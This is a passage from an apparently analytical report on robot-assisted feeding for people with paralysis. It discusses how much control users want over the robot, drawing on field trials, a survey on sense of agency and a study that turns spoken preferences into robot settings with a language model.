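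The effort of staying in control also depended on the input device. Participant 1 needed a median of 22 seconds to select a bite by voice, while those who used touch or a stylus needed about 6. He couldn't give voice commands while he was chewing or while anyone was talking, so the fork stayed in front of his face until both had stopped. Once, his phone mistook a number he mentioned in conversation for a command. Using a robot that waits for approval at each step takes him much more effort than it takes someone who can tap a screen.

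The meals also tested users' power to overrule the robot. When the arm made an unexpectedly large movement near the community researcher, he pressed the emergency stop and the arm halted at once. During participant 3's meal, a researcher pressed the same button after a similar movement and nothing happened, so a colleague shut down the software. The team later replaced a worn adapter. Participant 5 pressed the button by accident, and researchers had to restart the code before she could go on eating. The accident would have disrupted her meal much less if she could have undone the stop herself.

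Nanavati and colleagues judge the robot against an 80% success rate for picking up food, which they take from the 2020 study as good enough for practical use. That study reported 70%. They reanalysed its data and attribute their higher figure to using a geometric mean, but a geometric mean can't exceed the ordinary average of the same numbers. They may instead have averaged the failure rates people would tolerate. Either way, users' tolerance for failure is less certain than a single threshold suggests.

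### Ten meals at home

The community researcher then used the robot at home for five days in a row, eating two meals a day with it. He ate in his wheelchair on three days and in bed on the other two. This time he could also change the robot's settings and steer the arm directly, by moving the fork or by turning one joint at a time. Researchers set up the robot and monitored its software.

At home the arm had to fit between his laptop, his mouth joystick and a bedside table. He began each meal by checking three poses that all the arm's movements passed through: above the plate, at rest with food on the fork, and in front of his face. If a pose didn't suit the room, he kept adjusting it and testing the movement until the arm stayed well clear of his computer.

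The tuning did not fix every failure. In poor light the robot located his face so unreliably that he refused to let it approach by itself, because he didn't want the fork near his eyes. He steered it to his mouth instead, which took many separate movements and a lot of concentration. He then found a shortcut the designers had not foreseen, changing the resting pose so that one button press would turn a single joint and bring the fork straight to his mouth.

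He also mixed manual and automatic control when the robot had trouble picking up food. Sometimes its planner rejected every route to the plate, so he moved the arm to a better starting position and let it try again. Damage in transit had also shifted the camera slightly, so the fork could land off-centre and the food could roll away. He would either let the robot bring the fork above the food, then pause it and finish by hand, or steer the whole movement himself.

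He fed himself at all ten meals. The robot brought at least 80% of the bites to his mouth by itself at six meals, and picked up at least 80% by itself at five. At the others, he needed to be able to command the robot as well as stop it, because a stop button alone would have let him prevent mistakes but not finish eating. An occupational therapist judged that the robot had raised his independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning a caregiver stands by and helps occasionally.

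He still found it rewarding when he had to take over. "It'll take me 3 times as long, but I'm not going to be frustrated," he said, comparing the robot with caregivers who fed him in ways he disliked. His view deserves weight because he has lived with paralysis for years. But he had also worked on the robot and learned how it operates, and another user might not have thought of changing the resting pose.

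### A robot that runs the user's own program

When the community researcher changed the arm's poses, he shaped movements that the robot later made by itself. The survey by Yang and colleagues suggests why this could preserve a sense of control. The researchers recruited the 21 participants, all aged 18 to 34, at a university and not through a disability group. They fitted a formula to the participants' ratings of four kinds of robot, on a scale from 1 to 5:

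sense of agency = 3.37 − 0.87 (if the robot acts autonomously) − 2.00 (if a third party programs or operates it) + 0.98 (if both)

| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user operates it remotely | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, and it then acts by itself | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programs it, and it acts by itself | 1.5 |
| A professional operates it remotely | 1.4 |

By this formula, people lose more agency when somebody else decides what the robot does than when the robot acts by itself. Autonomy lowers the rating by 0.87 when the user is in charge, but makes almost no difference when a third party is. Trust also affects the rating. A participant who trusted the professional operator would rate that robot at 2.6, about the same as the one she had taught.

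People explained that they could teach, test and correct their own robot. In this report's terms, such a robot acts without commands but defers to a goal the user set in her own way.

The survey can't isolate this explanation, though. In its descriptions, the user could take over the taught robot with a controller whenever she was dissatisfied, but no such option was mentioned for the manufacturer's robot. The manufacturer's robot could also start chores that nobody had asked for. Part of the difference in agency may therefore come from the user's authority to overrule the robot, or from the robot waiting to be asked, rather than from who wrote the program. A fairer comparison would give both robots the same controller and the same chores.

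### Do users always want more control?

People with and without impairments readily hand over control when the step is tedious and the result matters little to them. The community researcher liked choosing the arm's poses, but when the team showed him how he could define nearby obstacles for the robot's planner, he said, "Totally automate that." In the survey, the two autonomous robots were the favourites for watering plants and fetching the mail. Over 90% of those who stressed that these chores were low-risk ranked one of them first.

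Users are also glad to be relieved of repeated small decisions. Gupta and colleagues studied two feeding systems with what they call implicit control, in which the robot acts by itself but adjusts to the user's natural behaviour. One uses glasses with a motion sensor and a contact microphone to detect chewing and speech, and holds back the next bite until the user seems ready. Seventeen people, two of whom had motor impairments, compared it with a robot that waited for them to open their mouths and one that fed them at fixed intervals. All seven participants who commented on workload said the glasses reduced it.

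The second system tracks the user's face and gaze for signs of discomfort, then changes how fast the fork approaches and how far away it stops. Twenty-six people, none with impairments, compared it with a robot that never adapted. Across the two studies, 24 of the 30 relevant comments described feeling in control because the robot responded to the user. One of the two participants with impairments said of the glasses, "I'm in control of the meal". The fixed-interval robot cut workload about as much but left people feeling less in control, so people seem to feel more in control of a robot that acts by itself when it responds to them.

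This evidence is about how control feels, not whether the user can overrule the robot. A user may enjoy feeling in control and still have no reliable way to refuse a bite. One participant believed that reacting would stop the arm, but this would work only if the camera recognised the reaction. Gupta and colleagues accept that such a system could include an explicit safety override. Their evidence on control is also fairly weak, because a single person coded the comments for each system, some of the researchers had helped to build the systems, and users of the second system were asked which robot they would keep and why, without any mention of control.

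People hand over less control when the robot is less reliable. The community researcher let the robot approach his face in good light but steered it himself in bad light. When the glasses failed to detect that someone was still chewing, that person had to watch the robot more closely, which offset some of the work the automation had saved. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people who would otherwise depend on a caregiver may tolerate such errors better than people who could do the task themselves. The campus meals offer mixed support for this. Of the two participants who sometimes feed themselves, one gave the robot an F and the other a B+.

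But participants in the survey wanted more control when a task was risky. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching medicine while the user recovered from surgery, they overwhelmingly ranked the robot they would operate themselves first and the fully autonomous one last. They may have assumed that controlling the robot themselves would be safer. That is plausible for a healthy student with a good controller, but some participants rated the self-operated robot lower because they doubted that they could operate it well. If the woman's hand shakes, steering a cup of hot tea herself could be riskier. She might reasonably let the robot hold the cup level while she decides when to move it.

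The social setting can make people want more control or less. The glasses appealed to people eating in company, who wanted less control over timing so they could talk without stopping to signal for a bite. But when Yang and colleagues asked about playing a board game with the user's ill mother or feeding the dog while the user was away, participants most often wanted to operate the robot themselves. Some preferred even a hired operator to a robot acting alone, because they wanted a person involved in a task that expressed care.

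Some of the variation is personal. A few people preferred opening their mouths to wearing the glasses because it let them send a clear signal, and one pointed out that to delay the glasses-based robot, they had to invent a behaviour that would hold it back. Others liked the robot that never adapted to their faces because it was consistent. Preferences varied similarly in earlier studies of mostly non-disabled people, where some participants chose nearly full assistance and others preferred slower help that left them feeling in control.

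Users don't always want control over every movement. The claim that they always want more control is more plausible if it means choosing the goal and being able to intervene. In the home deployment, the community researcher often left the path of the fork to the robot, but he chose each bite and could pause the arm whenever he liked. His predecessor, who died before he could test the robot at home, had explained the appeal in similar terms: "it would be me feeding me". He expected to adapt to the robot's way of moving, so he can't have meant control over each movement.

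### Should users set the robot's deference themselves?

If preferences differ this much, the designer could let each user decide how far the robot follows her commands and how far it acts on the goal it infers. Some people who used the robot that adapted to their faces were glad that it came closer or moved faster, and others that it stopped further away or moved more slowly, so no single default would have pleased everyone. A setting that suits a user this year may also not suit her next year because, as Gopinath and colleagues point out, her abilities may decline with a degenerative disease or improve with rehabilitation.

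The objection is that every choice takes attention, and users may have little to spare. The community researcher met three of his five goals for his week with the robot: eating while watching television, having dinner alongside a caregiver, and eating while a caregiver did other work. He could not eat breakfast or a snack while working, because he had to keep looking at the robot and, since he dictates text, couldn't write while chewing. The robot felt like an interruption in the morning, but he enjoyed it in the evening.

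His caregivers would also have to do some of the extra work. One caregiver said that when he was in a rush, they had no time to set up the robot and had to feed him themselves. The user thought it would be reasonable for them to refuse if setting up and adjusting the robot took too long. A robot that gives its user more control can therefore go unused because it makes more work for caregivers.

Designers can save users some attention by letting them choose which steps need their approval. On the feeding robot's standard settings, each bite takes about five inputs: tapping the food, picking an outline, and approving three movements. That makes 150 inputs over 30 bites. If the user lets the robot make the three movements without approval, the total falls to 60. For example, after trying to spear food, the robot continues if its detector's confidence that there is food on the fork stays at 75%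 or above for three seconds, returns to the plate if it stays at 25% or below, and otherwise waits for the user.

Tuning saves time only if the settings last. Suppose the woman spends 10 minutes adjusting her arm and saves 5 seconds on each reach. She recovers the time after 120 reaches, or six days at 20 a day. If a new table height or chair position forces her to start again every morning, she spends 10 minutes a day to save less than two. People also don't always use the controls they are given. Participants in the Collier study did not adjust their assistance dial in two-thirds of trials. A robot that stored her settings for each place would help, as would a faster way to specify them.

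Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, tested whether ordinary speech or writing could be that faster way. Their participants were ten adults with partial or complete paralysis that limited their use of their arms. They watched videos of a robot preparing a meal and expressed their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them. Each person used three methods:

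| Method | Time taken | What it asked of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Choose a level for each behaviour in seven situations |
| Pairwise comparison | Stopped at 30 min | Choose between two versions, up to 153 times |
| Natural language | 6 min 16 s | Comment freely on each phase of the task |

Participants completed about 41 of the 153 comparisons in half an hour, so the full set would have taken nearly two hours. They rated the workload of natural language lower than that of the comparisons on every scale. They also found it less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, though it took two minutes longer. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher with natural language than with the questionnaire, which Shankar and colleagues attributed to one participant who was exhausted from doing the comparisons just before. Without that participant,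 both averages were lower than with the questionnaire. With only ten participants, excluding one can reverse a small difference, so the safest conclusion is that natural language and a short questionnaire are both far less tiring than long rounds of comparison.

A language model then turns the comments into rules. It first sorts each comment into categories that occupational therapists use, to work out whether a complaint reflects a physical limit, a habit or a feeling of being unsafe. If a user says that she dislikes having the robot on her left, the model might set a medium distance as the default and a larger one for approaches from the left. The software converts these rules into a short series of yes-or-no questions for each behaviour. It repeats the process ten times, and a second language model picks the version with the fewest structural faults. If every version has faults, the system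 asks a person to review them.

Shankar and colleagues report that occupational therapists found the resulting rules safe and faithful to what users had said. But participants in the comparison of methods only watched recordings in which a hidden operator handled the objects, and none of them lived with a robot that followed the rules. People may tolerate a speed on a screen that would alarm them if the arm were beside their head. The second model also checks only the form of the rules, so a well-formed rule that misstates what the user wants would pass. People can inspect the rules, however. If a rule slowed the arm on the woman's left, she could read it and say that she had meant her right, in a few seconds and without moving the joystick.
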